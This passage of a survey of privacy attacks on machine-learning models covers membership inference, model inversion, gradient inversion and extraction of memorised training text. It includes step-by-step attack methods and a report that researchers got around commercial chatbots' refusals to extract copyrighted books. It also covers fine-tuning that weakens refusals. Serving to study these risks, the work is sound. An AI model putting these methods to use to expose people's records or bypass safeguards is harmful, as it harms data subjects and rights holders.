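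Leakage can rise before it falls as the amount of training data grows. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 140 million parameters for one epoch on datasets of 50,000 to 10 million texts. The attack's AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both extremes. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found a similar rise and fall during the training of a single model. They suggest that the model at first has high losses on all data, including members, then overfits the small amount it has trained on so far, and generalises better as that amount grows.

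### Do larger models leak more?

In Knolle and colleagues' audit, larger models exposed more patients. On the skin photographs, no patient had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, and 1 in 10,000 did with a larger network of the same type. With two versions of a vision transformer, a newer and much larger type, the shares were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The trend on chest X-rays was similar but weaker.

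Hayes and colleagues found no such trend when they trained language models with the standard recipe. The AUC was 0.592 for the model with 10 million parameters, 0.699 for 85 million, 0.547 for 489 million, 0.654 for 604 million and 0.553 for about a billion.

The amount of training data could explain much of the disagreement. Knolle and colleagues kept the dataset the same as the models grew, while the standard recipe gives a larger language model proportionally more text. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the attack found more members as the models grew. Duan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They attacked Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data, and their best attack on Wikipedia articles had an AUC of 0.504 for the smallest model and 0.579 for the largest. Leakage seems to depend on a model's capacity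 relative to its data. A hospital that adopts a larger model without adding patient records should expect more leakage, whereas a developer who also adds data may not see an increase.

Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly constant results under the standard recipe and could not fully explain the variation they found. Training settings may partly explain it, since the team attributes a difference of about 0.1 in AUC between two runs of the same model to different learning rates. The two studies also measured different things, as Hayes and colleagues pooled all texts into one AUC, while Knolle and colleagues counted highly exposed individuals.

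Knolle and colleagues' largest increase, from 1 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 10, came from using the same transformer design with images of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64. The extra detail, rather than a larger number of parameters, probably made individual patients easier to recognise.

### Why early results on language models looked so strong

Several earlier papers had reported AUCs of 0.7 or more on large language models without using reference models. Researchers outside a company rarely know what its model trained on, so they used dates to decide which texts were members. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

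Articles from different years differ in topics and vocabulary, and an attack can detect those differences instead of membership. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed this with a classifier that counted words and never queried a language model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the supposed members in the WikiMIA benchmark, far more than the best published attack did.

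Duan and colleagues measured how much the dates of members and non-members affect membership inference. When both came from the same period, their best attack on the largest Pythia model had an AUC of 0.579 on Wikipedia articles. When they replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, the same attack on the same model had an AUC of 0.796. The newer articles shared fewer seven-word phrases with the training data.

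In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained comparable groups of members and non-members without training a new model. Pythia's developers shuffled the training texts, published the order, and saved copies of the models during training. Wang and colleagues attack a copy saved shortly before the end of the first epoch, so the texts already used in training are members and the remaining texts are non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups should differ only by chance.

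Classifiers with no access to the model had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505 on this split, which suggests that the split works. Six published attacks did no better, with AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None of these results was statistically distinguishable from guessing. The benchmark leaves out the strongest attacks because training their reference models would cost too much. Its results therefore do not contradict Hayes and colleagues, who showed that such attacks can find a modest signal. The benchmark also works only for models whose developers publish the training data, its order and intermediate copies of the model.

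Commercial models rarely meet those conditions, so evidence about them is weaker. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's models using only the text they return. The attacker gives the model the start of a document, asks for several continuations, and measures how many phrases they share with the real continuation. Newer models such as GPT-4o resisted the attack better than GPT-3.5 did. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that WikiMIA, one of their benchmarks, may have the date problem. They also built a harder test from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, which reduces differences in topic but leaves the difference in dates.

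### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a special purpose by training it on a smaller dataset, such as a company's own documents. This makes membership inference easier, because the dataset is small and training often passes through it several times. If the original model is public, the attacker can also use it as a reference model that was not trained on the private data.

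Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the two models token by token in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. In one test, fine-tuning lowered the average loss per token by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on non-members from the same field. The drops were similar because fine-tuning teaches the model the vocabulary of the whole field. The largest drops came from specialist terms that occur in both groups, and these drops can hide the small differences that reveal membership.

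Chen and colleagues' attack compares the two models' losses on short runs of tokens. Each run counts only as a vote for or against membership, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the result. Across eleven datasets, the attack's average AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%. The attacker needs the loss for every token, which open models and some commercial interfaces provide.

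### Can membership inference prove that a model used someone's data?

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies would like to show that a model trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference cannot give them convincing evidence. An accuser has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the accusation were false:

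false-positive rate = Pr(test is positive | the model trained on the same data without the disputed work)

To estimate how often the test would be positive if the work had not been used for training, the accuser would have to train models on the same data without the work and test them. An outsider does not know the rest of the data or the exact training method, and could not afford to train such models anyway. Knolle and colleagues could make this estimate for their medical models because they trained all of them.

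Zhang and colleagues reject three ways around the problem. An accuser could test the model on documents written after its training data was collected, but this brings back the date problem. Documents from just before and just after the cut-off date are more alike, but testing on them can't show whether the model was trained on older works. The official cut-off date may also be wrong, or the developer may have collected that type of document much earlier.

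An author could instead compare a published work with unpublished alternatives, such as earlier drafts. To show how this can fail, Zhang and colleagues suppose that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from the reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages that the book's publication added to the training data.

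Banaei and colleagues found that after they added scientific papers to a model's training data, its average log-likelihood per token also rose by 0.042 on similar papers they had not added. The added papers gained only 0.023 more than their held-out partners.

Even a sound test may not identify the exact document. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, and noted that a defendant could use this to discredit an auditor in court. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a high score in a copyright claim may come from a family of similar texts rather than the claimant's own. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in a training text with a random one, however, attacks usually classified the text as a non-member. Which error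 occurs seems to depend on the kind of change, and either one weakens the test as evidence about a particular document. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how an author with a grudge could also cause errors on purpose, by planting text online to make the test falsely indicate that a model trained on the author's work.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that can be added to existing attacks to limit the expected share of non-members among the records they flag. This helps someone screening thousands of records, but because the limit applies to an average, it does not give the probability of error for one disputed book.

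Another response is to test components that take little compute to retrain. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) attacked the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and is published by many companies. An attacker can train tokenizers with and without a particular dataset and compare their vocabularies with the published one. The attack reached an AUC of 0.771 for deciding whether a whole dataset was included, though the attacker still has to approximate the rest of the training data.

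Banaei and colleagues' results are a stronger reply, at least for open models and collections of documents. When they combined the evidence from 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5% false-positive rate detected training on the collection 80% of the time. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the published model from before this training stage. But few authors have such pairs, and few companies publish enough for anyone to train a close reference model.

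Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. The first is a canary, a random string that a publisher hides in a web page before anyone collects the page. Suppose the publisher picks one of a billion nine-digit numbers at random and later finds that the model gives it a lower loss than 99% of the others. If the model had not trained on the page, the chosen number would have had at most a 1% chance of ranking that high. This holds whatever else was in the training data, as long as the hidden number did not influence any of it.

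The second method is a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice set by a secret random key. Models that train on watermarked text pick up traces of the pattern, and a test can detect these traces even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Both methods require the owner to act before publication, so they cannot help with works already online.

The third works for existing texts. The accuser gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance. But a model can leak a text's membership without being able to reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the members that their attack had correctly identified among its 1,000 highest-scoring texts. Even the easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

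## How can a model be made to reveal what its training data contained?

The term "model inversion" refers to four rather different attacks. Three use a trained model, and the fourth uses the numbers that computers exchange while training one.

| | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker looks for | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A person's other fields and the outcome that the model predicts | The value of the missing field that fits best | One field |
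| Class reconstruction | A class label, such as a person's name | An input that the model assigns to that class with high confidence | A typical example of the class |
| Training-data extraction | A generative model, and sometimes the start of a document | Outputs that the model produces too readily for chance to explain | Passages of training data |
| Gradient inversion | An update shared during training | Records that would produce that update | The records themselves |

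### Attribute inference: from a drug dose to a gene

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for much of the difference, so researchers publish models that predict a patient's dose from genes, age, height and other information. The patient data behind these public models are often private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested whether an attacker could use such a model to infer a patient's genes from their dose.

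Their attacker has black-box access to the model and knows the patient's stable dose and some or all of the non-genetic fields. The attacker also knows how common each value of each field is and how large the model's errors tend to be, which studies often publish. The attack has four steps:

1. List every possible version of the patient's record that agrees with the known fields.
2. Run each version through the model to get a predicted dose.
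3. Weight each version by how common its values are and by how well the predicted dose fits the real one.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and choose the genotype with the largest total.

As a formula, the total for a genotype t is

score(t) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · Π pᵢ(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the versions x that have genotype t and match the known fields. Here y is the real dose, f(x) is the predicted dose, and pᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of patients with the value xᵢ in field i. The term π(y, f(x)) is the probability of a real dose y when the model predicts f(x). For a linear regression, it is the height of a normal curve centred on the prediction. The formula multiplies the shares as if the fields were independent, because the attacker knows how common each value is but not how often values occur together.

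In an example with invented numbers, the patient takes 24 mg a week, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 mg, and the attacker knows every field except VKORC1. The record then has one possible version for each genotype.

| Genotype | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit: exp(−(24 − prediction)²/128) | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.30 | 42 mg | 0.08 | 0.024 | 4% |
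| A/G | 0.40 | 32 mg | 0.61 | 0.243 | 44% |
| A/A | 0.30 | 22 mg | 0.97 | 0.291 | 52% |

The model changes the attacker's best guess from A/G, which would be right 40% of the time, to A/A, which has a 52% chance of being right. If the patient's age were also unknown, the attacker would repeat the calculation for every age group and add up the results.

The real model came from the records of 2,644 patients. The attack identified the VKORC1 genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. A model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained directly to predict the genotype did only about five percentage points better than the attack. Always guessing the most common CYP2C9 genotype was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the directly trained model did better. Access to a model therefore helps only when the missing field is strongly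 enough connected to the model's output.

The attack on VKORC1 was about three percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients. Most of its gain therefore also applied to people whose records were not in the training data, which is why some critics regard attribute inference as ordinary statistics.

### Class reconstruction: from a name to a face

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used a model's confidence scores to infer whether respondents to a lifestyle survey had admitted to cheating on their partners. They also attacked face-recognition models, where the attacker starts with only a person's name rather than a partial record.

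The attacker starts with any image, measures the model's loss for the chosen name, and works out how a small change to each pixel would affect that loss. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

x ← x − λ · ∇ₓ l(f(x; θ), y)

Here x is the image, y is the name, λ is the size of each step, and ∇ₓ is the gradient, which lists how much the loss changes with each pixel. Inversion uses the same kind of calculation as training, but it adjusts the image instead of the parameters θ, which stay fixed.

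Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart recovered recognisable faces this way. The attack needs no photographs, but it needs white-box access to compute the gradients. Rui Wen, Yiyong Liu and colleagues compared ten reconstruction attacks in another paper titled *SoK*. They note that the result depends heavily on the starting image, because the search settles on a nearby image that the model classifies with high confidence.

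Larger networks were harder to invert. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and a deep network may be highly confident about combinations that look like static to a person. According to *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020), earlier attacks had worked only on simple models such as linear and logistic regression, and attempts on even simple neural networks had not been convincing. One remedy is to penalise images too noisy to be photographs. Another is to favour images that produce averages similar to the ones that many networks store about their training data.

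*The Secret Revealer* restricts the search to realistic images. The attacker first collects public photographs of other people and trains a generative adversarial network, or GAN, on them. One half of a GAN, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The other half learns to tell generated images from real ones, and its verdicts push the generator towards more realistic output. The attacker then searches for the z that gives the lowest loss for the chosen name:

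minimise l(f(G(z); θ), y) over z

The search can now reach only images that look roughly like faces. The generator also fills in anything the target model doesn't determine, so much of the detail in a sharp picture may come from the public photographs.

Later versions also use the target model to train the generator. In KEDMI, the attacker has the target model label the public photographs, then trains the GAN to distinguish those labels as well as to produce realistic images. The attacker also searches for a range of likely images of the person instead of a single best one. In PLGMI, the attacker selects the public photographs that the target model most strongly associates with each name and trains a generator that takes the name as an input. Wen and colleagues classify all of these as white-box attacks that need images from a population similar to the training data.

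Some attacks need only black-box access. An attacker can submit public photographs to the model, record the confidence scores, and train a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the photographs from their scores. The decoder can then approximate an unseen photograph from its scores. An attacker who sees only labels can still search with a generator by trying many small changes to its input, z, and moving in the direction in which the model keeps returning the right name. Like the label-only membership attacks, this method uses distance from the decision boundary as a substitute for confidence.

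When *ML-Doctor* appeared in 2021, black-box inversion was weaker than white-box inversion. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) note in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* that black-box attacks with GANs can now produce better results than equivalent white-box attacks.

Researchers often measure an inversion attack's success by training a separate classifier on other data and counting how many reconstructions it assigns to the intended class. Shumaker and colleagues, who developed their tests for military image classifiers, combined this measure with three others into one risk score. They attacked three common network designs trained on ten classes of everyday images. VGG16 had the highest overall risk, but its reconstructions had the lowest accuracy of the three under the separate classifier. A ranking of models by inversion risk therefore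 depends heavily on the measure used.

Reconstructing training images can take a lot of computation. Shumaker and colleagues used a GAN trained specially for the attack and needed about 12 hours on two older graphics processors to reconstruct ten images per class. More demanding settings took about 37 hours.

### Training-data extraction from language models

A generative model produces text or images itself, so an attacker can look for training data directly in its output. The basic method has three steps:

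1. Generate a very large number of outputs.
2. Rank them by signs of memorisation. For example, a text is suspicious if the model's loss on it is very low but another model's is not.
3. Check the top candidates against the training data or, if that is secret, against a large collection of text that probably overlaps with it.

The second step is membership inference applied to the model's own output. Wang and Luan credit the link to a 2021 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), a paper on planting weaknesses that make extraction easier, recounts how Carlini's team extracted hundreds of memorised sequences from OpenAI's GPT-2. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. They did not have its training data, so they counted an output only if at least 50 consecutive tokens of it also appeared in a large collection of web text.

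Researchers who already have a document can test the model more directly by giving it the beginning of a passage and checking whether it continues with the original words, as *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes. The passage is usually 100 tokens long, with the first 50 in the prompt and the other 50 for the model to reproduce.

The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

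q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) · q(y₂ | p, y₁) · … · q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where p is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the continuation. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole passage in about 61% of attempts. At 0.9 per token, the figure is only 0.5%, and an attacker would need about 580 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage once.

A short match is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can complete a common phrase without having memorised any particular document. To measure how often this happens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ends. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for ten tokens and about 1.84% of the new ones, so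 about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be explained without memorisation. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%, and the only match among the new passages was text that the model had in fact trained on.

The same comparison can set a cut-off for individual passages. Cooper and colleagues compute

p-value = (1 + number of new passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

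where N is the number of new passages and the score is the probability of the exact continuation. If none of the 5,000 new passages scores as high as the candidate, the p-value is 1/5,001, or 0.02%. The result is only as good as the match between the two groups, so the date problem that spoiled earlier membership tests could return here.

Some ways of prompting a model produce false evidence of memorisation, even for long passages. If a chatbot repeats a sentence on request, this shows only that it can copy. A less obvious case is a published test that searches for a prompt shorter than the text the model produces in response, and treats success as evidence of memorisation. Using Llama 2 13B, a model that Meta released in 2023, Cooper and colleagues found such a prompt for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a statement that a basketball player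 made in 2026, which could not have been in the model's training data.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and compute the exact probability that it would generate a given passage, without having to generate the passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimates. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short excerpt of its opening.

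Cooper and colleagues examined four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. They paired each one with a newer book by the same author and set a cut-off at the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token passage of the newer book, excluding quotations from older works. They counted any passage of the older book with a probability above this cut-off as memorised. By this standard, the model had memorised almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Even when they required probabilities 100,000 times higher than the cut-off, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still qualified, so small differences between the paired books are unlikely to explain the result.

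Far less of the text would ever appear in the model's output. The cut-offs were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, and a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if each passage could differ by up to five tokens.

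**Commercial models.** Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may also filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

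Ahmed and colleagues scored the output by finding long passages that matched the book almost exactly and in order. They joined matches separated by only a few different words and discarded passages with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of words in the remaining matches divided by the length of the book. The table gives each model's best run on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

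| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of three other books, two of them out of copyright. But most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. They also used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking of the companies. It does show that a model's refusals are poor evidence about what it has memorised. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

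**A disputed claim about fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning a chatbot can weaken its refusals and bring out text from its earlier training. In 2024, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used fine-tuning to extract parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure is invalid. It counts matches as short as five words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts contained detailed plot summaries that were about half as long as the passages the model was supposed to recall and often included exact phrases from the book. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but they generated each passage 100 times and counted a match anywhere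 in the book. That produces about 100 times as much text as the book, enough for many short matches to occur by chance.

Cooper accepts that the longest matches in the paper, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine extractions, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a great deal of memorised text. Cooper helped develop a rival measure, so is not a neutral judge. But the paper lacks an obvious check, running the same procedure on books the models could not have trained on. Until someone does that, the 85–90% figure is weak evidence of memorisation.

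### Gradient inversion: from a shared update to the records

In federated learning, each participant shares an update, usually a gradient, which lists how much the loss changes with each parameter. Because the gradient depends on the participant's training records, an attacker may be able to reconstruct those records from it.

A very small model shows why. Suppose it computes a score from a patient's age and weight:

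score = w₁ · age + w₂ · weight + b

For one patient, the gradient for w₁ is δ · age, the gradient for w₂ is δ · weight, and the gradient for b is δ, where δ depends on the model's error. If the hospital shares the gradient (−35, −40, −0.5), anyone who sees it can divide the first two numbers by the third and learn that the patient is 70 years old and weighs 80 kg. With two patients, the gradient is the sum of their contributions, so this simple division no longer works.

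A method called Deep Leakage, from 2019, works on larger networks. The attacker makes up a random record x′ and label y′, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until it matches the real gradient g:

minimise ‖∇θ l(f(x′; θ), y′) − g‖² over x′ and y′

The attacker needs only the model's parameters and the shared gradient. Unlike class reconstruction, this attack can recover the particular image a participant used.

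Recovery becomes harder as participants combine more records in each update. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) say that earlier attacks based on direct calculation recovered only about half of a batch of 100 records from a single update, even when the attacker controlled the model's parameters. They borrowed a technique from error-correcting codes, which recover missing pieces of a message. Their attacker recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from the ImageNet photograph collection just by observing normal training. An attacker who could manipulate the model recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred.

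Text is harder to recover than images because a single wrong word can change the meaning of a medical note, while a photograph with slightly wrong pixels is still recognisable. The attack in *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless recovered whole batches of text exactly. It checks whether a token's vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, is a combination of the vectors in the gradient. This works only if the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has entries, often 768 or 1,024 in small models. Otherwise, the gradient's vectors can be combined to produce any vector, so every token in the vocabulary passes the check.

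In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, got past this limit. Their attacker is an ordinary participant who follows the rules and never sees another participant's individual update. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker compares the joint model before and after a round of training to work out the average gradient G, then removes their own contribution. With c participants, the average gradient of the others is R = (c · G − G_own) / (c − 1).
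2. In many models, the table of token vectors changes only for tokens that occurred in the training text. The rows that changed therefore reveal which tokens the other participants used.
3. The attacker assembles these tokens into candidate sentences, using the gradient and the model's own predictions to decide which token is likely to come next.
4. The attacker computes the gradient that each candidate would produce and keeps the candidates whose contributions are present in R in consistent proportions.
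5. The attacker subtracts those contributions from R, which makes the remaining sentences easier to detect, and starts again at step 2.

In one test, the update came from four participants with 32 short film reviews each. It covered 2,048 tokens, and the model's vectors had 768 entries. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes recovered another 49. All 100 were word for word, and the attack produced no false sentences. The best result with up to four times as many tokens as vector entries was 80.2%. Shrikanth and colleagues also ran three earlier attacks, including DAGER, and none recovered a complete sentence.

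The claimed 100% precision does not hold in every setting. When the texts were up to 96 tokens long, only two-thirds of the sentences the attack accepted were correct. Recovery also fell to about 40% with 512 sentences and approached zero with much larger updates. The full attack relies on a design feature of the Pythia and GPT-J models. Against GPT-2, which has a different design, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, of which 38 were exact. Adding random noise to the shared gradients stopped the attack at every noise level tested. Without noise, averaging over a few participants protects short texts poorly.

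Stored embeddings can also reveal the documents they were made from. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image, and many search systems store one for every document. An attacker who obtains the embeddings and can query the model that made them can compute embeddings for other documents and use those pairs to train a decoder that turns embeddings back into text. The black-box attack on face recognition uses the same approach, but this attack targets the stored documents, whether or not any model has trained on them.

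## When is a reconstruction a leak, and when is it only a good guess?

The warfarin attack used a patient's dose to guess a gene. Frank McSherry, a computer scientist who helped invent differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result), argued in a 2016 blog post that such a guess need not breach anyone's privacy. Shokri and colleagues take up his argument. The link between the gene and the dose holds for all patients, so the attack worked almost as well on people who were not in the study.

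A stricter standard, the Dalenius desideratum, would rule out even this. It requires that a model reveal nothing about a person that was not already known. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can meet it, because a useful model must reveal something new about the people it is applied to.

### Attribute inference and imputation

Survey researchers have long filled in missing answers by imputation, which predicts a missing field from the person's other fields and from patterns in complete records. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested whether access to a trained model lets an attacker infer more than imputation does. They trained neural networks on 50,000 Texas hospital records and 50,000 US census records, then tried to infer people's gender, race or ethnicity.

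The first results supported McSherry's position. In three of four tests, always guessing the most common value did at least as well as three of the four attacks. The fourth attack, which multiplied the model's confidence by the probability from imputation, was about as accurate as imputation alone.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attack infers rare values, so Jayaraman and Evans also had the attacker pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data. Random picks would be right 28% of the time. The table shows the share of correct picks by how many other records from the same population the attacker had.

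| Attacker's own records | Imputation alone | Imputation plus black-box access | Imputation plus white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

In the white-box attack, the attacker enters "Hispanic" in every record and looks for neurons, the network's computing units, that respond more strongly when the entry is true. The attacker then uses the ten best neurons to score each new candidate. This helps a lot when the attacker has little data but hardly at all when data is plentiful.

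The size of that gain is uncertain because imputation's accuracy was erratic on small samples. In a similar search for Asian people in the census data, imputation was right 25% of the time with 500 records and 55% with 50. A better imputation method might reduce the gain.

Jayaraman and Evans also checked where the white-box attack's information came from. On average, the attack correctly identified about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation had classed as non-Hispanic. After they removed these patients from the training data and retrained the model, the attack still identified about 23 of them. It also identified about 11 Hispanic patients it had previously missed, so some of the change was probably random variation between models. Most of the exposure seems to have come from patterns in other people's records.

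These results support McSherry's account of how the attacks work, but the attacks can still do harm. Jayaraman and Evans argue that when an attacker infers someone's ethnicity or illness, the harm is the same whether or not that person's record was in the training data. The "it's only science" defence also relies on the pattern being public. If only a hospital has enough data to find a pattern, releasing its model reveals it to everyone. Jayaraman and Evans cite Graham Cormode's earlier argument that an inference from population data is a privacy risk whenever it makes guesses about an individual more accurate.

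The source of the information matters most when choosing a remedy. Patients who withhold their records prevent a leak from their own data, but an attacker can still use a model trained on other people's records to infer facts about them. Preventing that inference requires the model's owner to restrict access or limit what the model reveals.

### Comparing members with non-members

To find out whether a model leaks its training records in particular, researchers can run the same attack on members and non-members. Yeom and colleagues define the difference as attribute advantage:

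attribute advantage = Pr(correct guess | member) − Pr(correct guess | non-member)

Suppose an attacker can guess a gene correctly 40% of the time without a model. With the model, the attacker guesses correctly for 57% of non-members and 60% of members. The attribute advantage is the difference between those two rates, 0.03. The model improves guesses about members by 20 percentage points, but 17 of those points come from a pattern that applies to everyone.

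Yeom and colleagues also consider measuring the full 20 points by comparing the attack on members with the best guess possible without the model. They prefer the narrower measure because the broader one would count a general pattern learned by the model as a leak. But an attacker can raise the narrower measure by deliberately guessing wrong about people who seem to be non-members. Yeom and colleagues reply that an attacker who can do this must already be able to detect membership, which is itself a privacy loss.

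Attribute advantage depends on overfitting and on how strongly the hidden field affects the prediction. Suppose half of all patients have a gene variant that changes the predicted dose by τ, and that the model's errors are normally distributed. Their standard deviation is σ_in for members and σ_out for non-members. An attacker who picks the value that gives the smaller error has

attribute advantage = Φ(τ / 2σ_in) − Φ(τ / 2σ_out)

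where Φ(t) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The table uses invented standard deviations of 4 mg for members and 8 mg for non-members.

| Effect of the gene on the dose | Correct for members | Correct for non-members | Attribute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 60% | 55% | 0.05 |
| 10 mg | 89% | 73% | 0.16 |
| 40 mg | almost 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

When the effect is 40 mg, the attacker can infer almost everybody's gene, yet the attribute advantage is close to zero. A low attribute advantage therefore means that joining the study added little risk, but the model may still be unsafe to release.

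### Turning one attack into the other

Yeom and colleagues prove that an attacker can turn attribute inference into membership inference. The attacker starts with a complete record, hides one field, and runs the attribute attack to guess it. If the guess is right, the attacker calls the record a member. This membership attack's true-positive rate is the attribute attack's accuracy on members, and its false-positive rate is the attribute attack's accuracy on non-members, so its membership advantage equals the attribute advantage. So if no membership attack works on a model, no attribute attack can do better on members than on non-members.

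The conversion also works in the other direction, but with a loss. An attacker who knows everything except one field, which has m possible values, picks a value at random and runs a membership attack on the completed record. If the result is "member", the attacker guesses that value, and otherwise gives no answer. The attacker picks the right value only once in m times, so

attribute advantage = membership advantage / m

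With three possible genotypes, a membership advantage of 0.3 becomes an attribute advantage of 0.1. Trying every value and choosing the most common one that passes the membership test can work better. Yeom and colleagues found that this method had a larger attribute advantage than the direct attack on the warfarin data when the model was heavily overfitted. On Netflix ratings, no method could effectively infer whether a user had rated a particular film.

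These proofs limit only the extra risk to members. Jayaraman and Evans showed this by repeating their white-box attack on a hospital model trained with differential privacy. The attack's picks were right 49% of the time for members and 48% for non-members, so membership made almost no difference. But an attacker with only 50 records did far better with the model than with imputation alone.

### When inversion exposes individuals

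The imputation objection is weakest when a class represents one person. A face-recognition model has a class for a named person only because it trained on that person's photographs, and an attacker could not work out what that person looks like from general knowledge of faces. When Shokri and colleagues ran the face attack on a model trained on CIFAR-10, where a class such as "truck" contains many different objects, it produced unrecognisable images.

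Records that are rare or repeated are also more exposed, as the membership attacks on unusual mammograms and repeatedly inserted papers showed. Those attacks measured memorisation, which is necessary for reconstructing a particular record.

Long word-for-word passages are also hard to explain as good guesses. Cooper and colleagues ran tests on newer books by the same authors to measure how much a model can guess without having trained on the text. Testing an attribute attack on non-members serves the same purpose.

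### How much must the attacker already know?

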